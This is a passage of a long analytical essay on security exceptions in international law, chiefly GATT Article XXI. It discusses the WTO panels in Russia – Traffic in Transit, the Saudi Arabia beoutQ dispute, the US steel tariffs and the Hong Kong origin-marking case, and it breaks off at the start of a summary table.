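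After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United Kingdom gave notice that it would detain foreign nationals whom it suspected of terrorism but could not deport. In 2004 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted that there was an emergency but examined whether the detentions fit the government's reason for them. British suspects could be as dangerous as foreign ones, yet the law did not apply to them. Foreign suspects could go free if they left for another country, which made little sense if they were as dangerous as ministers claimed. The court held that the detentions were disproportionate and discriminatory. It could go further than the ICJ did in 2008 because the emergency clause in the European Convention on Human Rights is not self-judging.

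### Statements on security measures and withdrawal

The 1982 GATT decision on security measures, which followed the embargo on Argentina, is much weaker. It provides that governments "should be informed to the fullest extent possible" of trade measures taken under Article XXI. The word "should" allows governments to stay silent. The decision sets no deadline and does not require reasons. It also preserves each government's right under Article XXI(a) to withhold information it considers sensitive. The decision therefore gave a complaining government little to use against an embargo beyond the public record of it.

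The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires more, since a withdrawing state must name the extraordinary events it relies on. In 1993 North Korea named an American–South Korean military exercise and the conduct of international nuclear inspectors, who had asked to visit two sites. Because it had to give reasons, other governments could dispute them, and the Security Council called on it to reconsider. North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect, though probably more because of negotiations with the United States than because of the criticism. In 2003 it announced its withdrawal again and claimed that only one day of the notice period remained. The Security Council did not decide whether the withdrawal was valid.

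### How often states comply

It is hard to measure compliance with duties that apply only when a state invokes an exception, because nobody has a full list of the occasions when a report was due. The COVID-19 pandemic offers a rough test, since nearly every European government restricted movement and assembly in 2020. Only ten of the Council of Europe's 47 members gave notice that they were suspending rights. Many of the others thought the ordinary limits on those rights already allowed their measures, so their silence was not necessarily a breach. But the United Nations Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, complained that several states had suspended rights without notifying anyone.

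There are better figures for WTO members' duty to report their subsidies to one another regularly, which is routine and involves no security claim. Bahamas Trade Info's *Transparency on subsidies remains central focus of SCM Committee* (2026) reports that the chair of the WTO's subsidies committee, Jungsoo Hur, expressed concern about continued low compliance at its April 2026 meeting. At that time 80 members had still not filed their notifications for 2021, and 78 had not filed for 2023, according to World Trade Scanner's *WTO Flags Poor Subsidy Reporting Compliance, Urges Transparency*. The WTO has 166 members, so almost half had not filed for each of those years. For 2025, 100 had not filed.

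These figures do not show that governments would ignore a duty to explain a security measure. A subsidy report can cover hundreds of programmes, while explaining a single refusal takes one letter. Some governments also lack the staff to compile a subsidy report, which is presumably why the committee urged members to seek technical help from the WTO Secretariat. Still, the figures show what can happen to a reporting duty when a government loses little by neglecting it. Turkey, by contrast, lost a case on the terms of its own notice.

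### The objection that reasons become boilerplate

A government that must give reasons can learn to use the same stock wording every time. Uruguay came close to this in 1979, when its military government notified the United Nations that it was suspending rights under the Covenant. It gave no facts and claimed that the emergency was "a matter of universal knowledge". AI developers could also use stock wording in the reports that lawmakers have begun to require from them. Such wording may even do harm if it lets officials feel that they have accounted for a decision they never properly considered.

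The first reply is that a reviewing body can refuse to accept a stock phrase as a reason. Several Uruguayan politicians complained to the Human Rights Committee that the government had banned them from politics for fifteen years. In 1981 the Committee held that a state's right to suspend the Covenant might not depend on a formal notice, much as the ICJ later separated Article 2(c) from Article 17. But it also held that Uruguay had to give a sufficiently detailed account of the facts. Uruguay had not, and the Committee found the ban unjustified. The ICJ's remark about a bare reference to Article 2(c) also supports this reply, as does the 2019 WTO panel's requirement that a government spell out the security interest it is defending.

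This reply depends on how much detail the reviewing body demands. The ICJ accepted Clément's note even though it was general, while Keith thought it did not justify the refusal. A government's lawyers could reasonably conclude from the judgment that a few sentences about intelligence documents are enough.

The other reply, which does not depend on a court, is that even a short, conventional reason commits the government to one account of its decision, which others can compare with what its officials say elsewhere. After the United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in January 2020, it wrote to the Security Council that it had acted in response to an escalating series of armed attacks in recent months. Two days later, President Trump said in an interview that he believed Iran would have attacked four American embassies. The letter had not mentioned any such plan. No court reviewed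 the killing, but critics used the difference to question whether an imminent attack had been the real reason.

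## Russia – Traffic in Transit: the first ruling, 2014–2019

In *Djibouti v. France* the ICJ reviewed a self-judging clause in a convention between two countries. Its judgment did not settle how much a tribunal could review under Article XXI of the GATT, a security exception shared by more than 160 governments, some of which had always held that they alone could judge when it applied. A WTO panel first ruled on that question on 5 April 2019. It rejected Russia's claim to be the only judge of its own security measures, reviewed them, and found in Russia's favour.

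### The transit restrictions

In 2011 Ukraine signed a free trade agreement with Russia and other former Soviet republics. It later joined the early talks on the Eurasian Economic Union, a closer bloc with a common customs tariff. After a change of government in February 2014, it instead signed an association agreement with the European Union, the political part in March and the trade part in June. Russia annexed Crimea in March, fighting broke out in eastern Ukraine, and several Western countries imposed sanctions on Russian people and companies. In August Russia responded by banning many foods, farm products and raw materials from those countries.

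After talks with Russia, the EU and Ukraine postponed the trade part of their agreement until the end of 2015. Russia's prime minister said that Ukraine could not belong to both free trade areas, because European goods might enter Russia disguised as Ukrainian ones. The talks failed in December 2015, and the EU and Ukraine began to apply the agreement on 1 January 2016. The same day, Russia suspended its free trade agreement with Ukraine, began charging ordinary duties on Ukrainian goods and extended the food ban to them.

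Russia also restricted goods from Ukraine that were only passing through Russia on their way to other countries:

- From November 2014, goods that were on the food-ban list and subject to plant or animal health checks could not enter Russia through Belarus. They had to use designated checkpoints on the Russian side of the Eurasian bloc's outer border.
- From 1 January 2016, all road and rail cargo from Ukraine to Kazakhstan had to enter Russia from Belarus, with seals and registration cards that officials checked on the way in and out. Russia applied the same rule to cargo for Kyrgyzstan from 1 July 2016.
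- From 1 July 2016, Russia banned transit to those two countries altogether for goods on the food-ban list and for any goods on which the Eurasian bloc charged an import duty. The Kazakh or Kyrgyz government could ask Russia for an exemption, but Ukraine said that Russia had never granted one.

Ukraine brought the dispute to the WTO in September 2016. It relied mainly on Article V of the GATT, which guarantees freedom of transit by the most convenient international routes and forbids distinctions based on the goods' origin or destination. It also complained that Russia had not published its rules properly and had broken promises it made on joining the WTO. Russia did not answer these claims on their substance and relied almost entirely on Article XXI(b)(iii), which covers action taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

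### What the governments argued

Russia told the panel that an emergency had arisen in 2014 and threatened its essential security interests. It argued that this statement was enough. In its view, the WTO could not determine what a member's essential security interests were, what would protect them, or whether an emergency existed. Russia concluded that the panel lacked jurisdiction and should only record that Russia had invoked the article.

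The United States took part as a third party, a member with an interest in the case that is neither complainant nor defendant. It first wrote that the panel "lacks the authority to review the invocation of Article XXI". It later accepted that the panel had jurisdiction, because members had set it up to hear Ukraine's complaint, but called the dispute non-justiciable, arguing that no legal criteria existed for judging what a member considers essential to its security. Ukraine would have received no ruling on its complaint under either argument.

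Ukraine replied that Article XXI was a defence like any other, so Russia had to prove that it applied. Otherwise, Ukraine argued, a defendant could decide the case by declaring its own breach justified. Ukraine accepted that each member chooses how much protection it wants for its security. But it argued that a panel must interpret the words "essential security interests", look for a rational relationship between the measure and the interest, and ask whether the government could reasonably have thought the measure necessary. It later replaced "reasonably" with "plausibly". The panel adopted a test very close to this wording and ruled against Ukraine under it.

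Most of the other third parties that made arguments thought the panel could hear the case, but they disagreed about how closely it could review Russia's use of the article. Brazil observed that Russia had put the article before the panel by invoking it. Australia wanted a "sufficient nexus" between the measure and the security interest. The EU and Moldova agreed with Ukraine that a panel must interpret "essential security interests", while Canada, China and Japan would have left members wide discretion over their interests. Of the third parties that accepted some review, Singapore wanted the least. It considered even the existence of an emergency "inherently subjective" and wanted the panel to ask only whether a government had acted capriciously.

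### Who decides whether there is an emergency

The panel began in paragraph 7.53 with the principle that a tribunal may determine the extent of its own jurisdiction. Lauterpacht had relied on this principle against the French reservation in 1957. The panel then noted that the WTO's agreement on settling disputes lists special procedures for particular subjects but none for Article XXI. Russia's use of the article therefore came within the panel's terms of reference.

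This did not settle Russia's objection, which rested on the meaning of Article XXI. If the article let the government invoking it decide every question, a panel with jurisdiction would still have nothing to decide. So the panel had to interpret the article before determining what it could review.

In paragraph 7.63, the panel set out three possible readings of "which it considers". The phrase could apply only to "necessary", to the security interests as well, or to both of these and the three numbered subparagraphs. The panel tested the broadest reading first and admitted that the grammar allowed it.

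The panel's main objection, in paragraph 7.65, was that the subparagraphs could not limit a government that also decided whether the listed circumstances existed. This objection rests on the principle of *effet utile*, that an interpreter should give every part of a treaty some effect.

The argument is strong against Russia, which denied that anyone could review anything, but weaker against Singapore's position. A government that must act in good faith could not honestly call a period of calm a war, so the list would still exclude some claims even if the government judged for itself what fell within it. The panel's better argument against Singapore is that whether a measure dates from a time of war is a matter of fact, and a government has no special insight into it that would justify deference. The panel thought the same of an "emergency in international relations", although it conceded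 that the boundaries of that phrase are less clear. Schill and Briese had divided the article in much the same way ten years earlier.

The panel also considered the purpose of the trade agreements, which is to give members secure and predictable access to one another's markets. In paragraph 7.79 it said that Russia's reading would turn Article XXI into a "potestative condition", one that a party can fulfil or not as it pleases. Lauterpacht had condemned the French reservation on the same ground, but he concluded that a promise subject to such a condition was void. The panel instead treated the result as absurd and therefore read the clause more narrowly.

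The panel found no support for Russia in seventy years of argument between governments or in the ICJ's case law. Members had no common understanding of the article, and the panel set aside the *Nicaragua* and *Oil Platforms* judgments because the treaties in those cases lacked the words "which it considers". In 1947 the American delegates had voted to let a member judge only the necessity of its action, and the records from that year confirmed the panel's reading. In paragraph 7.100 the panel concluded that invoking the article was not "an incantation that shields a challenged measure from all scrutiny".

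The panel rejected the American argument along with the Russian one, since both depended on the article being entirely self-judging. It added that the ICJ does not refuse to answer a legal question just because the dispute behind it is political.

### The emergency of 2014

The panel interpreted "emergency in international relations" using the surrounding text. The phrase "war or other emergency" makes war one example of a larger category, and the other subparagraphs deal with nuclear materials and military supplies. An emergency must therefore raise similar interests, which the panel described as defence and military interests or the maintenance of law and public order. Political and economic disputes are normal between governments and do not qualify unless they raise such interests (para. 7.75). Armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, and general instability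 in or around a state can qualify (para. 7.76).

"Heightened tension or crisis" could cover many situations. *The Russia – Traffic in Transit Panel Report*, a post on the International Economic Law and Policy Blog published the day the report came out, called this "a low standard" and said that any of the US military operations then under way abroad would meet it. The requirement in paragraph 7.75 narrows the definition, but a government with troops in action can usually point to a defence interest.

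Russia did very little to show that the emergency existed. It referred in general terms to the events of 2014 and said Ukraine knew what they were. At the panel's second meeting it described a "hypothetical" country whose neighbour suffered unrest near the border, lost control of that border, saw refugees leave and imposed sanctions. The panel asked how closely this resembled the real situation. Russia's representative answered that the hypothetical was a way to avoid disclosing information, and pointed to a paragraph in a report Ukraine had written for a routine WTO review of its trade policy. There, Ukraine blamed its poor economic performance partly on the annexation of Crimea and "the military conflict in the east".

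Ukraine objected that governments do not write these reviews for use in litigation. The panel allowed the reference because Russia used it only to identify the situation it meant. In paragraph 7.119 it found that Russia had identified the emergency clearly enough by giving its date, its connection with Ukraine, its effect on the border and the sanctions that followed, all of which were public knowledge.

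To establish that this situation was an emergency, the panel relied on two UN General Assembly resolutions that Ukraine itself had put in evidence. The first, of March 2014, concerned Ukraine's territorial integrity. The second, of December 2016, condemned the occupation of Crimea and referred to the Geneva Conventions, which apply in armed conflict. The panel also cited the sanctions that other countries had imposed on Russia. All the transit restrictions dated from this period, so they also met the timing condition.

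In paragraph 7.121 the panel said that it did not matter who was responsible for the emergency. This differs greatly from customary necessity, which a state cannot plead if it contributed substantially to the danger. Although the resolution of December 2016 treated Russia as the occupying power, Russia could rely on the resulting emergency to restrict its neighbour's trade. The panel had a practical reason not to assign blame, since doing so would have meant ruling on the conflict itself. Good faith might still have limited Russia's use of the exception, because a state that provokes a crisis to escape its obligations is not using the exception honestly. But Ukraine said that Russia's motive concerned trade with the EU, and nobody suggested that Russia had annexed Crimea to escape its GATT obligations.

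### Essential security interests and the plausibility test

After deciding that an emergency existed, the panel turned to the opening words of Article XXI(b). In paragraph 7.130, it defined essential security interests as those connected with a state's basic functions of protecting its territory and people from external threats and keeping law and order at home. These interests vary with a country's situation and perceptions, so each member may generally define its own.

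The panel then held that the duty of good faith limits this freedom. A member may not escape its obligations by relabelling trade interests that it had agreed to deal with under the GATT as essential security interests. Paragraph 7.134 therefore requires a government to state its security interests in enough detail to "demonstrate their veracity".

Under paragraph 7.135, the further an emergency is from armed conflict or a breakdown of public order, the more specific the government must be about the interest it is protecting. When there is fighting along a border, anyone can see what the state has to protect, and a long explanation would add little. After a diplomatic quarrel or a cyberattack of uncertain origin, a panel cannot work out the interest from the circumstances, so the government has to explain it.

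Good faith also governs the link between the interest and the measure. Under paragraph 7.138, measures must meet "a minimum requirement of plausibility", meaning that they must not be implausible as protection for the interests the government has named. A panel applying this test does not ask whether the measure works, is the best option or does more damage than it needs to. If the measure passes, the government decides whether it is necessary (paragraph 7.146).

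The panel accordingly divided the questions in Article XXI(b)(iii) as follows:

| Question | Who decides | How closely a panel looks |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a war or other emergency in international relations? | The panel | It finds the facts for itself |
| Did the government act during it? | The panel | It compares the dates |
| What are the essential security interests? | The government | It checks good faith and requires a sufficient statement |
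| Is the measure connected with those interests? | The government, within limits | It rejects only an implausible connection |
| Is the measure necessary? | The government | It does not review the answer |

### Why Russia won

Russia had never explicitly said which interests it was defending. The panel found its account "minimally satisfactory", because the emergency was close to the "hard core" of war and Russia had at least mentioned the security of its border with Ukraine. The panel also noted that Russia had adopted the 2016 measures under a 2006 law that allows the president to impose sanctions in response to national security threats. This was some evidence that Russian officials saw the measures as a security response when they adopted them, and had not invented that reason for the litigation.

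Ukraine argued that the 2016 restrictions were retaliation for its trade agreement with the EU. The panel agreed that Russia had adopted them in direct response to that agreement but called this only a partial explanation. In paragraph 7.142 it reasoned that the change of government, the decision to sign with the EU, the breakdown in relations with Russia and the sanctions were all part of one chain of events. It reasoned similarly about the 2014 restriction, which stopped traders from getting round the food ban. Russia had imposed that ban in response to Western sanctions, which were themselves a response to the emergency.

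The panel also observed that all the restrictions affected goods crossing from Ukraine at a time when the border was insecure. Despite evidence that some trade still crossed the border, it concluded that the restrictions were closely enough related to the emergency that Russia could plausibly have adopted them to protect its security.

Article XXI therefore covered the measures, and Russia had not broken the GATT or the promises it made on joining the WTO. The panel treated the exception as a reason there was no breach, rather than as an excuse for one. The committee that reviewed the *CMS* award against Argentina had drawn the same distinction in 2007. In case one of the parties appealed, the panel also examined the main claims about transit, and found that Ukraine would have made out a case under Article V if Russia had acted in normal times.

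### A measure that would fail

Suppose two countries are exchanging artillery fire across a disputed border. One of them cites the fighting to justify a 40 per cent duty on washing machines from every country, and tells a WTO panel that it is defending its border.

The fighting is an emergency, and the government imposed the duty during it. The interest is genuine and obvious enough to state in one sentence. But the duty has no sensible connection with defending the border. Washing machines do not threaten the border, most of them come from countries not involved in the fighting, and the duty lets them all in as long as the importer pays. The panel could reject the claim without asking whether a lower duty would have been enough. If it also learned that the country's only washing-machine manufacturer had requested a 40 per cent duty the year before, the duty's real purpose would be fairly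 clear.

Small changes make the case harder. If the government said it needed the factory to make shells in wartime, its argument would resemble Sweden's 1975 claim that it had to be able to make its own shoes. A panel would then want to know, for example, whether anyone had planned to convert the factory. If the duty applied only to the hostile neighbour's washing machines, it would probably pass, since reducing an enemy's income is a common purpose of sanctions. The test can catch a government that uses a real emergency to protect an industry from all foreign competition, but it will seldom catch one that uses the emergency to hurt the other country involved.

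### Whether the test is too weak

Critics have objected that Russia met the panel's test too easily. The legal scholar Viktoriia Lapa pointed out that the panel required little of Russia in identifying the emergency. She also thought it odd that a government worried about its security had imposed partial restrictions instead of a full embargo.

*Separating the Political from the Economic* (Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen, 2021) tests the panel's conclusion against trade data. It supports the panel's legal reading of Article XXI but argues that the panel applied the plausibility test in a circular way. The panel showed that Russia's measures had responded to events in the emergency, and inferred that they protected the interests the emergency had raised. But a government can also respond to an emergency for commercial reasons. The panel's wording makes this mistake easy, because in paragraph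 7.138 it asks about the link between the measures and the security interests, while in paragraph 7.139 it asks whether the measures were too remote from the emergency.

Ukraine's exports to Kazakhstan fell from $2.1 billion in 2013 to $1.07 billion in 2014, by another third in 2015, and by 44 per cent in 2016 to about $400 million. Its exports to Kyrgyzstan fell by 47 per cent in 2016. Ukraine's exports to other markets had also been falling but began to recover in 2017, while its exports to these two countries did not.

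These figures are weak evidence of Russia's purpose. The first transit restriction came only in November 2014, so most of that year's fall must have had other causes, including the war. The later figures suggest that the 2016 restrictions did serious damage, but so can measures taken for security reasons.

Russia's ban of July 2016 depended partly on whether the Eurasian bloc charged a duty on the product, and Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen found that this led to strange results. Railway passenger coaches with a top speed below 250 kilometres an hour carried a 10 per cent duty, so Russia banned them from transit. Faster coaches were duty-free and could still cross by way of Belarus. It is hard to see why only the slower coaches would threaten Russia. The ban also covered some kinds of steel pipe but not closely related kinds.

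Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen attribute the distinction to tariff revenue. They estimate that duties on eleven of Ukraine's main exports to Kazakhstan would have been worth at least $70 million in 2013. This explanation is incomplete, because the bloc collects no duty on goods that never arrive. Russia was probably more worried that traders would declare goods as bound for Kazakhstan and then sell them in Russia without paying duty. That would fit its prime minister's complaint about European goods disguised as Ukrainian ones and explain why duty-free goods did not concern it.

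If so, the ban on dutiable goods mainly protected customs revenue and Russian producers, which comes close to the relabelling that the panel condemned in paragraph 7.133. The ban on goods from the food list is easier to defend, because the same kind of smuggling would have weakened Russia's response to the sanctions. WTO rules allow panels to request information, so the panel could have asked Russia to explain the difference without ruling on necessity. It considered the two bans together and did not discuss why duty mattered.

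This is a good criticism of how the panel applied the test, but a weaker one of the test itself. Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen suggest that a stricter review might have been warranted, like the one panels use for public health measures, which weighs a measure's contribution to its aim against its effect on trade. They acknowledge the difficulty that the health exception lacks the words "which it considers". A panel that did this weighing would be deciding necessity for itself. A partial restriction does not show bad faith either. A government may want to limit the harm to its own traders or to friendly countries such as Kazakhstan, and a rule that accepted only full embargoes as good faith would encourage governments to impose them.

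### Whether it is too intrusive

Russia and the United States objected to any review. Russia warned that involving the WTO in security disputes would upset the balance of the trading system and endanger it. The United States argued more precisely that a trade panel has no legal standard for telling a government what its security requires, and that a government will not accept the panel's answer.

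The panel's test avoids most of this problem by leaving that question to the government. The panel decided whether there was a conflict, when it began and whether the measures had some connection with it. Courts regularly decide such matters. The panel declined to say who had caused the conflict, and Russia won without giving it any secret information.

The objection has more force where a threat is real but not public. A government might learn from its spies that a foreign company is secretly helping a hostile army, at a time when relations look normal. Under paragraph 7.135, it would have to explain its interests more fully than Russia did, and a full explanation might expose the spies. Russia relied on its right under Article XXI(a) to withhold sensitive information, but the panel did not say how that right affects the duty to explain. The trade lawyer Isabelle Van Damme has argued that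 if citing Article XXI(a) were enough to satisfy that duty, the complaining country could hardly argue its case. Michael Hahn suggested in 1991 that a government that refuses to provide any information should bear the disadvantage and risk losing the exception.

Hahn's solution seems right for a government that says nothing, but the ICJ's 2008 approach offers a compromise for one that is protecting a source. The French judge in that case explained in a few paragraphs what kind of harm she feared from releasing the documents, without revealing their contents. A government could usually do the same for a panel.

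### Whether it has a basis in the text

The word "plausible" does not appear in Article XXI. The 1947 drafters also applied the ban on disguised restrictions only to the health and morals exceptions. One could infer that they chose not to restrict security measures in this way.

The panel's treatment of necessity strengthens the objection. Ukraine and the EU had cited an earlier WTO arbitration over bananas, in which the arbitrators reviewed a decision that the rules left to what a party "considers". In paragraph 7.147 the panel distinguished that case because the rule there expressly subjected the party's discretion to certain principles, and Article XXI does not. But the panel had just subjected a member's choice of security interests, and the link between those interests and its measures, to a duty that Article XXI does not mention either.

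The usual answer is that the duty of good faith applies to every treaty, even if the text does not mention it. This justifies some review for good faith. It does not explain why that review should cover a state's security interests and their connection to its measures, but not whether the measures were necessary.

The text of Article XXI(b) supplies a better answer than the panel gave. It protects only action that a government considers necessary "for the protection of" its essential security interests. A government that wants to protect its steelmakers is not taking that kind of action, whatever it says. The plausibility test helps a panel find out whether the government holds the required belief. A measure with no sensible connection to security is good evidence that it does not. An excessive measure is much weaker evidence, since frightened governments often overreact in good faith. On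 this view, the panel was right not to review necessity in ordinary cases, but wrong if it meant that panels must ignore a measure so excessive that nobody could have thought it necessary.

### How governments received the report

WTO members adopted the report on 26 April 2019, three weeks after its publication. Neither Russia nor Ukraine appealed, although the Appellate Body could still hear cases. Russia had little reason to challenge a ruling that upheld its measures, and third parties such as the United States cannot appeal.

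Ukraine complained at the adoption meeting that the panel "improperly bore the burden of proof and made the case for the ...". The United States, which had argued that there should be no ruling, called the report "seriously flawed" and also accused the panel of making Russia's case. It also objected to the panel's twenty pages on transit claims that the panel did not need to decide, which it called "advisory opinions". Under the reverse consensus rule, the United States could not block adoption by itself.

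The complaint about the burden of proof has some merit. Russia had not relied on the General Assembly resolutions, and the panel refused Ukraine's request to say so in its report. The panel replied that it may not make a party's case but may develop its own reasoning from the evidence. This is a fair answer on the existence of the emergency, since Ukraine could hardly deny the conflict its own exhibits described. It is less convincing on the security interests, which Russia was responsible for stating but the panel largely inferred.

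The case note *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2020), in the *American Journal of International Law*, was more favourable. It argued that the panel had closed a major loophole by refusing to let a government end a case by invoking Article XXI. It also argued that, by then setting a low threshold for governments to meet, the panel had taken away some of the arguments that governments such as the United States could use against the WTO. The note warned that the subparagraph on military supplies might still contain a loophole, because an army needs many ordinary goods.

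A panel report binds only the parties to the dispute. Later panels may depart from it but are expected to take it into account once it is adopted, and several governments already had cases waiting. The case that attracted the most attention concerned the tariffs on steel and aluminium that the United States had imposed in 2018 under Section 232, an American law on imports that threaten national security. The blog post of 5 April expressed doubt that the United States could connect those tariffs with the military operations that might count as its emergency, even under the panel's loose test.

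## Security claims multiply and panels reject them, 2017–2026

A series of security measures began while the panel in Russia's case was still at work. On 5 June 2017 Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt broke off relations with Qatar, accused it of supporting terrorism, and closed their ports and airspace to it. Qatar complained to the WTO about the three Gulf states within two months. In March 2018 President Trump imposed duties of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium on national security grounds, and nine WTO members complained.

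### How restraint broke down

In 2019 Japan cited security when it tightened controls on exports to South Korea of three chemicals used to make computer chips. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the EU, the United States and several allies withdrew normal tariff treatment from Russian goods. That October the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China. In 2025 it used Section 232, the law behind the steel tariffs, to impose duties on cars, copper products, upholstered furniture and kitchen cabinets.

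There seems to be no count of security claims that allows an exact comparison with the years before 2017, but panel records give a rough one. Before 2017 governments set up four panels to hear complaints about measures that the defendant justified by its security, and none of them interpreted the security exception. Between April 2019 and December 2022 panels issued seven reports that did. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the change, because four of the seven reports concern the same American tariffs and because until 1989 a defendant could block a panel. *United States—Origin Marking Requirement*, a case note in the *American Journal of International Law*, observes that for almost seventy years governments did not use dispute settlement to find out what the security exceptions meant.

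The Gulf measures were harsh, but governments had long imposed embargoes on countries they regarded as enemies. The steel tariffs broke more sharply with past practice because they applied to ordinary goods from friendly countries. The defence secretary, James Mattis, had told the Commerce Department that the armed forces needed only about 3 per cent of American steel and aluminium production. Canada, a military ally and the largest foreign supplier of both metals, was subject to the duties from June 2018. The American government had declined to defend its limits on cheese imports under the security exception in 1951, but by 2025 it was citing national security to restrict imports of kitchen cabinets.

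### Saudi Arabia and the pirate broadcaster

The next ruling on a security claim arose from the Gulf dispute. beIN, a Qatari company, had the rights to broadcast major football competitions in the Middle East. In August 2017 a service called beoutQ began copying beIN's channels and selling them to viewers, mainly in Saudi Arabia. Qatar complained that Saudi Arabia would not prosecute the pirates and had made it impossible for beIN to sue them. It relied on TRIPS, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property, which has a security exception in the same words as the GATT's.

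Saudi Arabia denied that the satellite operator Arabsat carried the pirated channels. Arabsat's experts had tested for them only on certain frequencies at certain times, and beoutQ had switched frequencies shortly before one of the tests. The WTO panel preferred the reports of four technical firms that had traced the signal to Arabsat's satellites. It also found that prominent Saudis had promoted the service and that a Saudi distributor had helped it.

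The panel found two breaches of TRIPS. Saudi Arabia had taken measures that prevented beIN, directly or indirectly, from hiring Saudi lawyers. These included what the panel called "anti-sympathy" measures, which Saudi media had announced the day after the break with Qatar. Saudi Arabia had also failed to apply criminal procedures to beoutQ, although TRIPS requires them for wilful copyright piracy on a commercial scale.

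Saudi Arabia refused to engage with Qatar in the proceedings and argued that its use of the exception ended the case. But it said it had "no problem with the good faith test", and both parties accepted the approach of the 2019 panel. Russia accepted it too, although it had argued in its own case that no panel could review a security claim. Only Bahrain and the United States told the panel that the exception was entirely self-judging.

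The panel found that an emergency had existed since 5 June 2017. It relied on the complete break in diplomatic and economic relations, which is rare even between hostile states, and on the accusations of terrorism. It took no position on whether the accusations were true.

Qatar and Japan objected that this reasoning might be circular, because a government could create an emergency by cutting ties and then use the emergency to justify cutting them. The panel avoided the problem by pointing out that Qatar was challenging measures other than the cutting of ties. The test still has a weakness, because a government may itself have created the emergency that a panel treats as an objective fact. A complete break with a neighbour has serious consequences, so few governments would stage one to get out of a trade rule. Accusations are much easier to make, and a panel should probably give them less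 weight when nothing else has happened.

Saudi Arabia said it was protecting itself "from the dangers of terrorism and extremism". Qatar called this vague, but the panel accepted Saudi Arabia's statement, reasoning that a government states its interest mainly so that the panel can test the measures against it.

The measures that stopped Saudi lawyers from acting for beIN, a Qatari company, passed the plausibility test. Saudi Arabia had expelled Qatari nationals and banned them from entering the country, as part of a policy of ending all contact with them. A government with such a policy might well stop the country's lawyers from representing a Qatari company.

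The panel rejected the security defence for Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute the operators of beoutQ. Prosecutors could have charged them without dealing with beIN or any other Qatari, because others had supplied evidence, including UEFA, FIFA and the English Premier League. The piracy also hurt rights holders from countries outside the dispute. Brazil told the panel that it could not see how protecting a copyright pirate served essential security. The panel found that the failure to prosecute had no logical connection to the policy of ending contact with Qataris, and no connection in time to the measures of June 2017.

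This appears to be the first time an international tribunal rejected a claim under an explicit self-judging clause because the measure had no plausible connection with the claimed security interest. The result depended on the panel examining each measure separately. The United Arab Emirates had argued that a panel could not separate the individual measures from the overall action of breaking off relations. If the panel had agreed, a government could have protected almost any measure by adopting it during a quarrel. The 2019 panel had examined Russia's measures less closely.

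The ruling gives less guidance on how the test would apply to a well-argued claim. Saudi Arabia denied that some of the measures existed, so it never explained how leaving pirates alone protected the country. If it had said that it wanted to weaken Qatar by reducing a Qatari company's income, the panel would have had a harder decision, although the damage to European and Brazilian rights holders would still have counted against the claim. A government that gives its reasons therefore has a better chance of passing the test, but it also has to defend them.

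### The steel and aluminium reports

The United States lost its first cases on the security exception on 9 December 2022. China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye had each challenged US steel and aluminium tariffs, and the same three panellists heard all four complaints (Raja 2022, in *Trade*). They concluded that the exception did not cover the tariffs. AIST's *WTO Rejects Section 232 Steel and Aluminum Tariffs* reports that they did not find that the United States had acted in time of war or another emergency in international relations.

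The United States had pointed to the world's excess capacity in steel and aluminium. The panellists accepted that this was a serious economic problem, but held that an emergency in international relations required critical tension between countries. They did not go on to consider whether the tariffs could plausibly protect American security.

The tariffs might well have failed that test too. Mattis's estimate of military needs counted against them, and so did their later use. Johnson points out in *WTO Panel Finds Against US Section 232 Tariffs, USTR Slams Findings* that the Biden administration used them to obtain quotas on metal imports from partners such as the EU. But the government could have replied that an army needs a domestic steel industry to survive in peacetime, much as Sweden had argued about shoes. By stopping at the trigger, the panellists avoided that argument and avoided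 accusing the United States of bad faith.

The Office of the US Trade Representative rejected the reports on the day they appeared, saying that the United States had held the "clear and unequivocal position, for over 70 years" that the WTO could not review security issues (USTR 2022). The United States did largely take that position with other governments after 1949, but its delegates took a different one when they drafted the exception in 1947.

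### Hong Kong's labels

Twelve days later another panel ruled on an American rule requiring importers to mark goods from Hong Kong as products of China. The United States had adopted it in response to the national security law that China imposed on Hong Kong in 2020. USTR cited the erosion of Hong Kong's autonomy and of its people's democratic and human rights.

The United States at first declined to say which part of Article XXI(b) it was using, because it considered the whole provision self-judging. It later said that its evidence best fitted the paragraph on war and emergencies. The WTO panel accepted this, but held that a government invoking the exception must identify the circumstance it relies on and prove that it exists, because otherwise a panel would have nothing to examine. The panel decided to consider that circumstance first, and to reach the question of security interests only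 if the United States had proved it.

The United States argued that whether a situation is serious, unexpected and dangerous is "inherently subjective". It also argued that "emergency" covered a wide range of situations, because the drafters had not written "war or other *similar* emergency". The panel consulted dictionaries and the French and Spanish texts, which are equally authentic and refer to "grave international tension". It concluded that an emergency meant a breakdown or near-breakdown in relations between states. Tensions over Hong Kong had grown, but RTHK's *Govt welcomes WTO ruling on origin marking dispute* (2022) reports that the panel found they had not reached this level. The United States and Hong Kong were still trading and cooperating on many matters.

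This standard seems stricter than the one Russia met in 2019, when the panel's definition included "heightened tension or crisis". Under that definition, the United States would have had a reasonable argument about Hong Kong, so its objection has some merit. Whether an emergency existed is a question of fact, but panels must also decide how severe a situation must be to qualify, and they have not all set the same threshold. That does not mean the government concerned should set it, since courts routinely apply terms such as "grave" and "serious".

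Considering the trigger first also has a drawback, because in peacetime a government that honestly fears for its security gets no more from the treaty paragraph than one that is pretending. There was little sign that the United States was using the Hong Kong labels to protect an industry, and its claim might have passed a test of honesty that the steel tariffs would have struggled to pass. Both claims failed because the trigger was not met.

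### Appeals into the void

The losing governments in all these cases appealed. Under WTO rules, a panel report binds no one until members adopt it, and they cannot adopt it while an appeal is pending. The Appellate Body has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019, so appeals now stay pending indefinitely. When Saudi Arabia appealed on 28 July 2020, the WTO acknowledged in its notice, reprinted in antidumping.vn's *Saudi Arabia appeals panel report regarding intellectual property measures* (2020), that nobody was available to hear the case. Saudi Arabia and Qatar restored relations in 2021 and ended the dispute in 2022.

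The United States appealed all five of its defeats in January 2023. The law firm Wiley concluded in *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports on Section 232* that the appeal put the steel disputes on hold indefinitely, so the United States would not have to change its tariffs.

| Panel report | Was there an emergency? | Plausibility test | Outcome |
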